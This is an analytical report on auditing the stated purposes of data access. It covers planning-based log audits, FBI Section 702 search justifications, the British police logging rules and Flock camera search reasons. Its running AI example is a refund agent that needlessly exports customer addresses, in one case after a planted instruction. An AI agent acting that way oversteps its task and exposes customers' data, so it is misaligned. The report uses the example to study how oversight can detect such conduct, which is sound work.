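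The algorithm never confirms that an action was for the purpose. When the X-ray is unclear, the doctor's log is consistent with treatment, but Tschantz and colleagues note that it is also consistent with a doctor who wanted the practice's fee. Their model does not quite support this, because the fee comes from sending the X-ray, so the later diagnosis would be redundant for profit under the rule in step 4. The example works if the practice earns its fee only by making the diagnosis.

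### The refund as a calculation

Suppose a successful refund on order 4417 is worth 10 and each action costs 1. The payment tool needs a reference from the order, so the agent has to read the order first. With so few steps, we can leave out the discount. Reading the order and making the refund scores 10 − 2 = 8, and adding the export lowers the score to 10 − 3 = 7.

The algorithm would reject the log at the export. Once the agent has read the order, making the refund right away is worth 10 − 1 = 9, while exporting the addresses first is worth only 8.

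Suppose the shop had recorded the purpose as "improve customer service", and its auditor gave the export a value of 3 because a full list of addresses could help the shop plan deliveries.

| Logged actions | Score for "refund order 4417" | Score for "improve customer service" |
|---|---|---|
| Read, refund | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Read, export, refund | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 + 3 − 3 = 10 |
| Result for the export | Rejected | Passes |

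The agent did the same things in both cases. Under the broader purpose, it would pass if the export had a value of at least 1, which the shop could easily claim. An agent that made the refund and then stopped would fail, because it had missed a chance to improve customer service.

The penalty of 1 per action also ignores how much data an action uses. An agent that carelessly read the order twice would score 7, the same as one that exported 12,000 addresses. The auditor could instead penalise data use, for example at 0.001 per record. The export would then carry an extra penalty of 12, and looking up a single address almost none. This would bring the GDPR's data minimisation rule into the calculation, but someone would have to choose the penalty per record.

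### What a log cannot settle

The earlier report *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) concluded that an auditor who sees only behaviour can never be sure of its purpose. For example, a refund agent that read order 4417 because of a planted instruction, and then made the refund, would score the same 8 as an agent that read the order to make the refund.

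Tschantz and colleagues consider proof of compliance practically impossible for this reason. They think this matters little, since a person whose actions all fit an allowed purpose is at least doing the right things. That argument is fair for the doctor with an unclear X-ray, whose patient needed the test anyway, but it is less reassuring when an agent has read a customer's details and may use them in a later session.

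An auditor can still use the method to decide where to look. If a shop forbids its agent to use addresses for marketing, Tschantz and colleagues would advise investigating only the logs that fit marketing and do not fit any allowed purpose. The address export on its own would be one of these. The method is harder to apply when one plan serves several purposes, because it is difficult to say which action was for which purpose, and they note in their earlier report that most people try to satisfy several purposes at once.

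Their first models also covered actions but not the use of information. A planner can read an address and let it influence a decision without any further entry in the log. Their follow-up, *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2013), uses partially observable models, in which the planner does not see the full state and has to act on what it has learned.

Small errors in the auditor's model can change the verdict. If the auditor of the refund had left out of the model that the payment tool needs a reference from the order, refunding without reading the order would score 9, and the algorithm would reject an honest agent for reading it. The discount γ can also change the verdict. Under "improve customer service" with γ at 0.9, the values after reading the order are 9 + 0.9 × 2 = 10.8 for making the refund first and 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 10.1 for exporting first. The export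 would fail again, only because it came before the refund.

Detailed models also take a long time to solve. Tschantz and colleagues tested a simple model of a doctor who could read patients' records in advance or spend the time studying. On a laptop, one audit took between 1.3 and 27 seconds when the model covered two patients and the doctor's last two actions. With three patients and the last three actions, it took between about 4 and 70 minutes. They had not optimised the program, and modern computers are faster, but the number of states would still grow very quickly as more patients and actions were added.

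The results were still useful as general guidance. When each patient had a 1 percent chance of being the next to arrive, reading a record was usually justified only if it helped that patient about 98 times as much as studying did. At 0.01 percent, it usually had to help over 9,500 times as much. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that a large hospital could forbid reading a record unless the patient is much more likely than average to need care. A shop could use a similar rule for agents that collect data in case it proves useful.

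**Mistakes and dishonesty.** The algorithm compares the log with a perfect planner, which Tschantz and colleagues accept is an unrealistic standard for people. AI agents also plan imperfectly. Suppose the refund agent believed there was a 20 percent chance that the customer had moved, in which case the refund would fail without the export. The export would be worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, more than its cost of 1. If the true chance was 1 percent, the export was worth only 0.1. An auditor who used the true figure would reject the log, just as if the agent had been stealing addresses.

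A stated purpose such as "Check whether the customer has moved" would point the auditor to the assumption to examine, though it would not prove what the agent believed. If the agent gave this reason for every refund, the shop could correct the agent's estimate or give the agent a tool that looks up one address.

Step 1 of the algorithm could also be unfair to agents because it rejects a planner that acts differently in the same state, and an AI model can produce different outputs from the same input. An honest agent that tried one search, returned to the same state and tried another could fail this step, unless the auditor's model included the failed search as part of the state.

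**Open-ended tasks.** A shop can draw a workflow for refunds because they are routine. But if the manager asks an agent to find out why complaints have risen and do something about it, nobody can list the steps in advance, because each depends on what the agent finds. A workflow loose enough to allow every reasonable investigation would also allow many unreasonable ones. The agent could write its own workflow before starting, but someone else would have to approve it, because the agent could include the export as a step.

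The planning method works better on unfamiliar sequences of actions because the auditor specifies the goal rather than the steps. But the auditor still has to assign a numerical value to every possible finding and remedy, and for most open-ended tasks these values would be guesses. Language models that judge actions directly, covered in a later section, can be used without these values.

Both methods therefore work best for narrow, repeated tasks. A shop that handles thousands of refunds could build one workflow or model, correct it when it rejects legitimate runs, and use it on every log. Tschantz and colleagues suggest refining models from experience in a similar way. For a task that an agent performs only once, building the model could easily take longer than reading the log.

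## Written justifications for FBI searches of intelligence data

Replaying a workflow or scoring a plan requires someone to model the task first. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has a simpler rule for some of its most sensitive searches. The employee must write down why the search is justified, and lawyers read the reason. The FBI introduced this rule in 2019 and has redesigned it twice since. A court, an inspector general and an oversight board have published accounts of it, so outsiders know an unusual amount about how it has failed.

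### Section 702 and the standard for a search

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lets US intelligence agencies compel American phone and internet companies to help collect the communications of foreigners outside the country, without a separate court order for each target. The agencies may not target Americans, but they do collect messages between Americans and targets. The FBI receives the data for only about 3 percent of targets, those relevant to its open national security investigations. Its staff may search that data for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant if the search meets a set standard.

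The FBI belongs to the Department of Justice (DOJ), and in 2024 Congress told the department's inspector general to review these searches. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2025), in *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices*, describes a standard with three requirements:

- **purpose**: the employee must be looking for foreign intelligence
- **justification**: specific facts must make the search reasonably likely to find it
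- **design**: the search must not bring up other information unnecessarily

An employee with a genuine spying case could still fail the design requirement by searching only for a common surname. Until April 2024, the FBI could also search the data purely for evidence of ordinary crimes. Congress then banned such searches, with narrow exceptions.

### From a menu to free text

For the programme's first decade, FBI staff did not have to write down their reasons for searching the data. In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme, found that the FBI had run so many unjustified searches that its procedures broke the statute and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The CIA and two other agencies with access to the data already required staff to write a reason for each search about an American, and the court wanted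 the FBI to do the same.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order in Response to Querying Violations* (2021) quotes an earlier suggestion that an FBI employee could often justify a search just by finishing a sentence. The sentence would say that the search was "reasonably likely to return foreign-intelligence information" "because", and the employee would fill in the reason. The court expected this to help overseers and to make employees think about the standard before they read any results.

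The FBI built the rule into its search systems in 2019. An employee had to label each search term as American, presumed American or neither. For the first two labels, the system hid the contents of any results until the employee gave a reason. The employee could type one or pick from a menu of common situations, such as a term that belonged to the subject of an investigation or to someone in contact with a surveillance target.

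By September 2021, the court had found that staff mainly complied by using the menu. The procedures required a written statement of facts, and the court doubted that picking from "broad, categorical justifications" produced one. The option "in contact with a surveillance target" had the same weakness as "resolve customer request" in the refund example. It could be true of the target's dentist or the target's accomplice, and a reviewer would not learn from it why searching for either was likely to find foreign intelligence.

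The court also objected to a default setting that labeled every search as a search for foreign intelligence unless the employee changed it. The label mattered because in some criminal investigations the FBI needed the court's permission to read the results of a search for evidence of a crime, and it had never asked for that permission. From March to May 2021, the FBI ran more than two million searches about Americans or presumed Americans. It recorded 14 of them as crime-only, then decided on review that none were. The court wrote that a figure of zero crime-only searches "strains credulity". If a system fills in a purpose by default, most log entries will show that purpose.

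In autumn 2021 the FBI began requiring employees to type the specific facts behind each search before they could read the contents of the results. They could still run the search first and, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), view metadata (the details of a communication other than its contents) without giving a reason. Staff of the board, an independent federal agency, wrote the report, and the board has not voted on it. Justice Department reviewers found that some employees had used work-arounds to open the contents without giving a reason.

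In September 2023 the FBI moved the text box to before the search. According to the Inspector General, this ended these work-arounds. It also stopped employees from basing their stated reason on the search results.

| From | What an employee had to do for a search about an American | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Nothing in writing | Overseers could not see why anyone had searched |
| 2019 | Choose or type a reason before reading the contents | Preset reasons left out the facts of the case |
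| Autumn 2021 | Type the facts before reading the contents | Metadata visible without a reason, and work-arounds for the contents |
| September 2023 | Type the facts before running the search | Depends on the employee labelling the search correctly |

It is hard to measure how much better free text worked than the menu. The FBI's internal auditors judged that 82 percent of a sample of 2,159 searches met the standard in the year to March 2021, when the menu was in use. For 558 searches between July 2021 and March 2022, the figure was 96 percent. But free text came into use partway through the second period, and the auditors designed the second audit to test other changes. Both samples also included data from other surveillance powers. The court's argument is better evidence against the menu than these figures, because a preset reason omits the facts that decide whether a search was justified.

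Free-text explanations are practical only if somebody has time to read them. In the year to November 2021, the FBI used nearly three million search terms about Americans, too many for lawyers to read a separate explanation for each. Most of the increase from the previous year came from a single cyber investigation. In the year to November 2024, the number was 5,518, which a small team can manage. An organisation whose AI agents make thousands of calls an hour would be much closer to the 2021 figure.

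### Disagreement about what the standard meant

In 2021, the court worried more about how the standard for searches was understood than about the form of the reason. Its "most acute concerns" were that the FBI and the Justice Department's National Security Division, which audits the FBI's searches, understood the standard differently, and that the FBI's reading was unreasonably lenient.

In August 2019 the FBI searched Section 702 data for about 16,000 people. The division judged the search improper for all but seven of them, who had ties to an investigation. The FBI maintained that the search was reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime for all 16,000. The court called this position "unsupportable". The published order blacks out who these people were and most of the FBI's argument.

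On 19 June 2020, an FBI office ran a batch search on 133 people arrested in connection with civil unrest and protests over the previous three weeks, to see whether the bureau's databases linked any of them to terrorism. The division found no reasonable basis for expecting results. The FBI replied that the search was likely to find evidence of a crime simply because the people had been arrested. It also argued that the search was likely to find foreign intelligence, citing information that the person who ran the search had not relied on. When employees write down their reasons before a search, reviewers can more easily spot a justification added later, because they can compare it with the original.

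According to the court, the protest search used data collected under parts of the surveillance act other than Section 702, where the government said practically the same standard applied. The Inspector General, however, lists what appears to be the same search among the violations of Section 702.

For over three years, one part of the FBI also routinely searched for people named in homicide reports, including the victims, their next of kin and witnesses. The FBI defended the searches for victims by arguing that a murder victim's details were likely to turn up evidence of a crime.

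Neither of the two large searches shows how well the menu works, because the first took place before the FBI introduced it and the second apparently fell outside the rule. A text box would not have solved the problem either. An employee could have quickly typed a specific and real reason, such as "The police arrested this person last week", and the FBI and its auditors would still have disagreed about whether it justified the search.

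The court said that lawyers' approval might not help if the lawyers shared the FBI's misreading of the standard. It ordered the government to submit the standard in full and explicit terms, or explain why that was not feasible, and to describe how it would make sure the FBI applied it properly. In November 2021 the division issued guidance with examples of proper and improper searches, and the government later stated the standard more clearly in the FBI's procedures.

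A shop could run into the same difficulty with its refund agent. If the agent writes "check whether the customer has moved", the manager and the auditor may disagree about whether this justifies looking at the customer file. They would have to agree on how much data such a check may use, preferably with examples. Otherwise the share of actions that passed review would depend mainly on who had reviewed them.

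### The figures for 2024–25

The share of reviewed searches that failed the standard fell from about 9.4 percent in 2021 to 3.1 percent in 2022, and to less than 1 percent in the year beginning 20 April 2024. In that year the National Security Division reviewed all 9,089 searches that FBI staff had labelled as being about an American. It found that 127 broke the rules, including 68 that failed the standard.

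| What went wrong | Searches | Met the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Typing error in the search term | 37 | No |
| Search broader than the one a lawyer had approved | 13 | No |
| Too few facts to expect foreign intelligence | 18 | No |
| No valid approval from a lawyer | 49 | Yes |
| Written reason insufficient | 3 | Yes |
| Search about the media without the deputy director's approval | 7 | Yes |

The last row is partly inferred. The Inspector General counts nine sensitive searches without the necessary approval. In two of them, a lawyer's approval had expired. Those two are presumably among the 49, because counting them there makes the rows add up to 127.

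A typing error counts as a failure of justification because an employee who misspells an email address has no facts about the address the system actually searched. In the first two rows, which make up 50 of the 68 failures, the search usually did not match the reason, though the reason itself may have been good. This mismatch is a failure of binding, and most of these errors could not happen if the system copied the approved term and its limits straight into the search. FBI and Justice Department staff suggested building the approval forms into the search system, but the system, which witnesses described as "clunky" and "brittle", is too old.

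Only 18 searches, or 0.2 percent, had too weak a factual basis, and one of those was a mistake in the search syntax. This figure depends on the division's judgement, as the Inspector General did not assess individual searches.

The figure also covers only searches that the FBI's systems recorded as being about Americans. The division separately examined 10,667 searches that staff in 18 field offices and one headquarters division had labelled as not about Americans, and found that 64 were about Americans. In 57 of those 64, the employee had not obtained the lawyer's approval that the correct label would have required.

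Most wrong labels seem to have been mistakes. One employee working from outdated guidance made 37 of the 66 that the division found across its reviews. But at least one employee had earlier mislabelled a search on purpose to see the results without writing a reason, although the search itself met the standard. That happened before the 2023 redesign, but a wrong label would presumably still let an employee skip the text box.

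In August 2024 the division learned that a filter in the FBI's main search system let employees pick out people who had been in contact with a surveillance target and read their messages. It concluded that each use of the filter was a separate search. The system had never recorded these searches, asked for a reason or required approval. The division thought that most of them would probably have met the standard, because each one narrowed an earlier search, but it could not check without records. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and later restored it with the usual prompts. Designers of purpose records for AI agents also have to decide what counts as an action. If an agent is allowed to export the whole customer file once and then filter it without recording why, reviewers will have no stated purpose to check for its later lookups.

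The FBI also does not track requests that its deputy director turns down. A former deputy director remembered refusing several sensitive searches, and another witness remembered "two or three", but the FBI could not produce any examples. It could have used records of those refusals to show staff which reasons are not good enough.

### How much the written reason contributed

The Inspector General considers it likely that the written reason helped to reduce violations, because it made employees think through the standard before they searched. The oversight board's staff reach the same conclusion about requiring the reason before the search. Neither measured the effect, and the Inspector General did not attempt to separate it from those of the many other changes:

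- June 2021: a lawyer must approve any batch of 100 or more searches.
- June to August 2021: searches leave out Section 702 data unless the employee chooses to include it.
- Autumn 2021: employees must type a reason before reading the contents.
- November 2021 to 2022: the FBI's staff receive new guidance and compulsory annual training.
- March 2022: searches about politicians, journalists and religious organisations need special approval.
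- June 2023: the FBI introduces escalating penalties for careless searches.
- September 2023: employees must type the reason before searching, and a lawyer must approve every batch.
- April 2024: under a new law, every search about an American needs approval beforehand and a Justice Department audit afterwards.

Penalties, universal approval and full auditing came too late to explain the fall from 9.4 to 3.1 percent between 2021 and 2022. The written reason could explain part of that fall, but so could the opt-in, the batch rule and the training.

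The evidence for the opt-in and the batch rule is stronger. Before 2021, many employees unknowingly searched Section 702 data when they queried several databases at once. The opt-in eliminated most of these searches. The division also found tens of thousands of improper searches run in batches between 2019 and 2021. Since the FBI began requiring approval for every batch in September 2023, it has found two batches that failed the standard. Because a batch applies one reason to many search terms, a single bad decision could noticeably raise the yearly failure rate, and preventing a few could noticeably lower it.

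The yearly rates are also hard to compare because, before 2024, they came from reviews of selected offices over short periods, usually 20 to 30 offices a year and fewer during the pandemic. One person can also change a rate considerably. According to the oversight board's report, 5.29 percent of the reviewed searches between December 2023 and May 2024 broke some part of the rules, but the figure would have been 1.61 percent without one analyst who had misunderstood the procedures.

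Another possibility is that employees stopped running doubtful searches. The number of searches fell so far that the remaining ones may have been those with the most obvious justification. The failure rate would then drop even if nobody understood the standard any better. This would still improve Americans' privacy, but it would not show that writing down reasons makes people judge their searches more accurately.

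The evidence that written reasons help reviewers is stronger. FBI staff do not have to write a reason for searches about foreigners, and auditors often ask about such searches weeks or months later. By then, employees may have forgotten why they ran a search and have to reconstruct the purpose from old files. One medium-sized field office has required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for all its Section 702 searches since June 2023. Witnesses there told the Inspector General that the lawyers could handle the work, and that agents and analysts liked having a record to protect them if anyone questioned a search.

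### Burden and missed searches

The FBI's searches about Americans fell from 119,383 in the year to November 2022 to 57,094 the next year and 5,518 the year after, then rose to 7,413 in the year to November 2025. The opt-in caused much of the first large drop, in 2021, but it cannot explain why the numbers kept falling for years afterwards.

FBI and Justice Department witnesses gave the Inspector General several reasons why employees might skip a search about an American, and one said some decide that the "juice is not worth the squeeze". The employee has to write the reason for the search, fill in a long form and wait for a lawyer, and may later have to answer questions from two sets of auditors. Many searches find nothing. Approval for sensitive searches can take weeks or months.

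Employees also worry about punishment, and some call the loss of access "FISA jail", after the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI decided more than 800 cases and found negligence in only six. All six employees lost access until they completed more training. But cases could take months to decide, and the FBI can suspend an employee's access in the meantime.

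Several witnesses were very concerned that employees were not running searches they ought to run and that the FBI could miss a threat. The oversight board's staff share this concern, and report anecdotal evidence that some employees may be reading through the data by hand to avoid running a search. That would be slow, and could well expose more of Americans' messages than a targeted search. But there is little evidence of serious harm so far. Nobody has systematically studied why searches declined. The Inspector General interviewed employees who run searches, and they had heard about reluctant colleagues, but none said they were reluctant themselves. Neither report identifies a threat that the FBI missed because someone decided against a search.

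The FBI's internal auditors have developed a training tool called the Query Assistant, which they planned to launch in August 2025. An employee enters a proposed search and its justification, and the tool rates the risk of a violation as low, medium or high and explains why. It can also compare the search with earlier ones that broke the rules. Some witnesses feared that employees would abandon good searches that the tool rated as high risk. The developers were also exploring machine learning to help employees write compliant justifications. This could save honest employees time, but a reviewer would then learn less from a well-written justification.

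The effort of writing a justification probably discourages FBI employees from running some weak searches, whether or not anyone reads the result. An AI agent can write a plausible reason in a second or two, and it doesn't get tired of audits. A shop that required its refund agent to explain every call would therefore get little of this deterrent effect, and would have to depend much more on whoever checked the explanations.

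### Section 702 since April 2026

The 2024 law renewed Section 702 for only two years, and it lapsed on 12 June 2026 after attempts in Congress to extend it temporarily failed (ABC News, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026). Collection has continued. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) explains that the court authorises it a year at a time, and that each authorisation remains valid for its full term even if the law lapses. The current authorisation lasts until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

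The rule on written reasons presumably still applies too, because it is part of the procedures the court approves along with the collection. The legal duty to audit every search about an American is less secure, because under the 2024 law it ended no later than 20 April 2026. The Inspector General had urged the National Security Division to continue reviewing all these searches.

Some members of both parties want to restore Section 702 through the annual defence bill. On 18 November 2026 it was unclear whether the bill would include it, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). More than 25 civil society groups oppose restoring it this way and want the government to obtain a warrant or other court order before it searches for Americans' private communications. A judge outside the FBI would then decide before each search whether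 the reason for it was good enough.

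## Reasons recorded for police database searches in Britain and the United States

Lawyers check the FBI's written reasons for searches about Americans, but police forces search ordinary records and camera data far more often, without a lawyer approving each search. Britain required its forces to log a justification every time someone consulted personal data, then repealed the requirement in 2025. In the United States, officers in thousands of agencies give a reason when they search a private company's licence-plate records, and journalists and campaigners have obtained millions of the resulting log entries.

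### Britain's logging duty

The British duty came from Article 25 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which governs how police use personal data. Britain copied the article into section 62 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* while still a member state. Police computer systems had to log each time personal data was collected, altered, consulted, disclosed, combined or erased. For consultation and disclosure, the log also had to "make it possible to establish" the justification, the date and time and, as far as possible, who was responsible.

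This wording did not specify what form the justification had to take, so a case reference might have been enough if it led an auditor to the reason for the search. The section also allows forces to use the logs only to check that processing is lawful, to monitor themselves and discipline staff, to keep data secure, and in criminal proceedings.

Systems set up before 6 May 2016 did not have to comply with the logging rules if doing so would take disproportionate effort. That exemption was due to end in May 2023, but the government extended it by three years. The Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Data Protection Act 2018 (Transitional Provision) Regulations 2023* (2023) gives the reasons. Many of the main policing systems already met most of the requirements, but some older off-the-shelf products did not let officers enter a justification at each access. Without more time, forces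 would have had to use workarounds such as paper records. Twelve EU countries had also postponed the rules for their older systems, from May 2023 to May 2026.

In the same memorandum, the Home Office announced that it would try to abolish the justification requirement. It called the requirement "notably the most difficult to automate" and "rarely used as a tool in misconduct investigations".

The first bill to include the change lapsed before the 2024 general election, and the new government included it in another bill. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Data (Use and Access) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2024) give a further reason for the change, which is that someone who looks at records improperly is unlikely to log an honest justification. Parliament passed the bill in 2025. Section 82 of the Act deletes the words "justification for, and" from the rules on logging consultation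 and disclosure. Forces must still log the date and time and, where possible, the identity of the person who consulted or disclosed the data.

### The case for and against the repeal

The technical objection is valid because software can record the time and the user's name automatically, but only the officer knows why they opened the file. The objection would be much weaker for an AI agent, which can write a sentence giving its reason with every call.

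The claim about misconduct cases is harder to assess because the Home Office gave no figures. Some older systems had nowhere to enter a justification, so anyone investigating misuse of those systems had none to consult. Discipline was only one permitted use of the logs. A force could also have used the justifications to check whether its routine searches were lawful.

The government was partly right about honesty, since an officer who looks up a former partner will not record that as the reason. But an investigator can try to disprove a false reason, for example by asking an officer who wrote "burglary enquiry" which burglary it was.

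Privacy campaigners opposed the repeal. The Open Rights Group's *Police to get more data powers despite Sarah Everard records breach* connects it with the case of Sarah Everard, whom a serving Metropolitan Police officer murdered in 2021. Days before the House of Lords debated the second bill, the force dismissed another officer for improperly opening files about her.

The force also gave a figure of 104 people, 68 officers and 36 other staff, whom it "initially identified as potentially accessing" the files without a legitimate policing purpose, so this is not the number who misused them. More than two thirds of the cases, so at least 70, required some action.

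Nothing in the campaigners' account suggests that a logged justification helped to identify any of the 104. A list of who had opened the files, and when, would have been enough to start an inquiry. The force then had to work out which of those people had a proper reason, which the repeal makes harder. The repeal could also be worse for honest staff, since up to a third of the cases needed no action and a justification written at the time might have cleared some of those people sooner.

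Statewatch's *UK: Law changes will make it harder to hold police to account* cites a West Yorkshire officer convicted under the Computer Misuse Act after searching police databases for people she knew. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, thinks the database logs probably helped to identify her, but acknowledges that press reports do not make this clear.

Neither side in Britain published any of the recorded reasons, so readers cannot tell how informative they were. In the United States, public records laws have allowed outsiders to read the reasons police recorded there.

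### The reason field in Flock's network

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, has installed more than 120,000 roadside cameras across the United States since 2017. The cameras photograph every passing car, and the system records its plate, make, colour and other features, with the time and place. About 7,000 law enforcement agencies use the network, according to *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026), a Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Police do not need a warrant to search the network.

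Until December 2025, Flock Safety's system prompted officers to enter a reason for the search, a case number or both. In slides for New Mexico legislators in July 2025, the company promised that the audit trail would keep the reason and the user's number indefinitely. It deleted the camera data after 30 days by default. Someone reviewing a search a few months later could therefore often read the officer's stated reason but not see what the search had found.

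Some departments set their own stricter rules. The San Diego Police Department's *Flock Metadata Documentation & SPLA Notifications* (2024) required all users of the system to enter a case or event number in the reason field, so that auditors could confirm that access was proper.

Each agency has one log of searches by its own staff and another, the network audit, of every search of its cameras, including those by outside agencies. The American Civil Liberties Union reported in October 2025 that about three quarters of Flock's police customers shared their data nationally. The reason an officer gave for a national search appeared in the network audit of every agency whose cameras it covered, so a records request to one small town could produce reasons given by police all over the country.

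### How much officers wrote

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, used such requests to collect logs of more than 12 million searches. Most of the recorded reasons were a few words long, and many were a single word. The Wisconsin Examiner's *Waukesha Sheriff's Flock Cameras Raise Questions* (2025) covers one county in more detail.

| Data | Period | Method | Finding |
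|---|---|---|---|
| EFF, national | December 2024 to October 2025 | Public records requests; over 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies | About 20 percent had vague reasons such as "investigation", "suspect" or "query" |
| National audit described by EFF's Dave Maass | Six months | Analysis of 11.4 million logged searches | About 14.5 percent had only "investigation"; 22,743 had only dots |
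| Wisconsin Examiner, statewide | Published August 2025 | Log from the police in Wauwatosa, covering at least 221 Wisconsin agencies | Nearly 20,000 had only "investigation", the most common entry |
| Wisconsin Examiner, Waukesha County sheriff | January 2024 to July 2025 | Public records request, analysed by computer | More than 6,700 had only "investigation", including misspellings and abbreviations |

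The two national sets may overlap. All four sets count searches, and an officer looking for one stolen car may run many of them. The Examiner did not give the total number of searches for Waukesha County, so the county's figure of 6,700 cannot be converted to a percentage.

A more important limitation of the Waukesha figure is that the log's case-number column was blank in the copy the newspaper received. Some of the searches labelled "investigation" may therefore have had a case number that would have led to a proper explanation. Lieutenant Nicholas Wenzel, a spokesperson for the sheriff's department, said that department policy also requires staff to document their use of Flock in their reports. A supervisor might be able to find the purpose of a search in those reports, but the other agencies whose cameras the search covered could not.

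Wenzel defended the word by listing what it can mean, from finding missing people to solving murders and package thefts. Deputies find the word convenient because it covers so much, but that also makes it useless for review. The same department gave "f" as its reason 806 times. Wenzel declined to explain that entry or others such as "freddy" and "hunt", because some of the investigations were still active.

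Officers elsewhere in Wisconsin had entered only a full stop as the reason for a search. The system required them to enter something but evidently did not check what it was. One member of the Waukesha city police entered a full stop in nearly 400 searches, and the department provided extra training after the newspaper asked about it. The West Allis police, who used the full stop more than any other agency in the state, did not suggest that their officers had done anything wrong.

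### Misuse in officers' own words

Other officers wrote exactly what they were doing, and much of what the public knows about questionable uses of the network comes from them.

Reporters obtained the log of searches of Flock's camera network from Danville, Illinois, for 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*. It contained more than 4,000 searches that state and local police had run for federal authorities or with a possible immigration focus. Officers had entered reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement). ICE had no contract with Flock, so a list of Flock's customers would not have revealed these searches.

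EFF found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, ran at least 38. Often the only reason recorded was "protest", which does not show whether the officer suspected anyone of a crime. Some searches were clearly meant to protect demonstrators, such as the 22 that police in Wichita, Kansas, ran after a tip that someone planned to cause harm at protests.

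Hundreds of searches out of 12 million is less than one in 10,000, although EFF could count only those it could identify from their stated reasons. Flock Safety's *Does Flock Enable Mass Surveillance* objects that advocacy groups tend to judge a technology by its potential risks as well as documented misuse, and that the term "mass surveillance" requires evidence of widespread, indiscriminate monitoring.

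In logs from June 2024 to October 2025, EFF also found more than 80 agencies that had entered "roma" or a slur for Romani people, often without mentioning a crime. When EFF asked some of them to explain, the police in Palos Heights, Illinois, said their searches all belonged to one investigation of suspected contracting fraud and accepted that the wording was inappropriate. Fairfax County, Virginia, which had more than 150 such searches, defended the terms, saying they were already attached to case files. EFF removed another agency from its list after learning that the word was somebody's name.

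These replies show that a short reason reveals little about why an officer ran a search. The Palos Heights entries suggested that officers were tracking people by ethnicity, but they may have been looking for a genuine suspect. Without the entries, though, nobody outside the department would have known to ask about the searches.

The same is true of the best-known search in the logs, for which a Texas officer entered the reason "had an abortion, search for female". Flock said the sheriff's office was looking for a missing woman at her family's request. EFF replied that the officer had given her suspected abortion as a reason for searching more than 83,000 cameras. Although the entry was unusually specific, Flock and EFF still disagree about the purpose of the search.

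In May 2026, EFF described more ordinary uses. Between January 2025 and March 2026, school police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches, over half of their total, to check whether families lived in the school district. The Buford schools defended these checks as a way to prevent residency fraud. Officers at 26 agencies had used the network for noise complaints.

Most of these officers probably wrote their reasons openly because they saw nothing wrong with what they were doing. The British government's argument about dishonest justifications doesn't apply to such people. An organisation can use their reasons to find where its staff understand the rules differently from the public, or from the organisation itself. Waukesha County's spokesperson said that the sheriff's department did not use Flock for general surveillance or traffic enforcement, but the department's log had 43 searches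 labelled "surveillance" and 30 labelled "traffic offense".

The argument fits officers who know that a search is forbidden. The Washington Post found at least 50 officers accused, charged or convicted of misusing Flock and similar systems, including to stalk girlfriends and former wives. In the records it reviewed, some officers had frequently looked up cars without giving details that linked the searches to a criminal investigation. One Georgia police chief searched for a former girlfriend's plate hundreds of times. In a case like that, the repeated searches are much better evidence of misuse than any reason the chief typed.

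### Whether exposure made officers write less

The ACLU predicted that publicity would make police less candid when recording their reasons for searches. It argued that the story would never have come to light if the Texas officer had left out the word "abortion", and that police around the country knew this.

There is some evidence that officers drew this lesson. In text messages that the news site Unraveled obtained, an officer on a task force of local police and federal agents complained of losing access to a colleague's Flock account. Somebody had apparently entered "immigration" as the reason for a search, which had brought the account "undue attention". The message also shows that officers were sharing accounts, so the name in the log was not always that of the person searching.

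Departments that heard from EFF often responded by changing how staff described their searches. Sacramento's police reminded their team "to be mindful about how they document investigative reasons". A representative of the Irvine police in California suggested using a case number or a different term. An auditor can follow up a case number, but switching to a politer term may only make the search harder to find.

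In December 2025, a police intelligence centre in the Houston area issued the clearest advice to write less. Its bulletin recommended that reasons be "as vague as permissible", with "Investigation" as its example, and an FBI agent in Atlanta forwarded it to colleagues. The bulletin came after H.C. van Pelt, a software developer in Iowa, built a website called Have I Been Flocked from logs that police agencies had released. Because of redaction mistakes, the logs included the licence plates of millions of people whom police had searched for, as reported in 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*.

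The bulletin responded to a genuine problem. According to the agent's summary, suspects could use the website to learn that police were investigating them, and might retaliate against officers or witnesses. 404 Media's *Police Told to Be 'as Vague as Permissible' About Why They Use Flock* notes that the bulletin gave no evidence that anyone was using the site this way. Van Pelt's *FBI Circulates Bulletin* goes too far in calling vague reasons "federal policy", because the document was a recommendation from a regional centre. But 404 Media's *Do Not Mention ALPR Usage* later reported that police in several states had received the advice.

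Whether officers followed it is much less certain. Vague reasons were common long before the publicity. The Waukesha records go back to January 2024, and the national logs already contained well over a million entries with only "investigation" as the reason. None of these analyses compares the same agencies before and after the stories appeared, which would be necessary to show a change. Flock then altered both the form and the logs, making such a comparison harder.

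### A filter on forbidden words

Flock first responded to the immigration and abortion searches with a filter, introduced in June 2025. Illinois forbids out-of-state police to search its licence-plate data for immigration offences, abortion or gender-affirming care. The filter checks the officer's stated reason and excludes Illinois cameras if the reason contains a forbidden term. Chris Colwell, a senior vice president at Flock, explains in *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety* that a blocked search does not query the agency's data at all.

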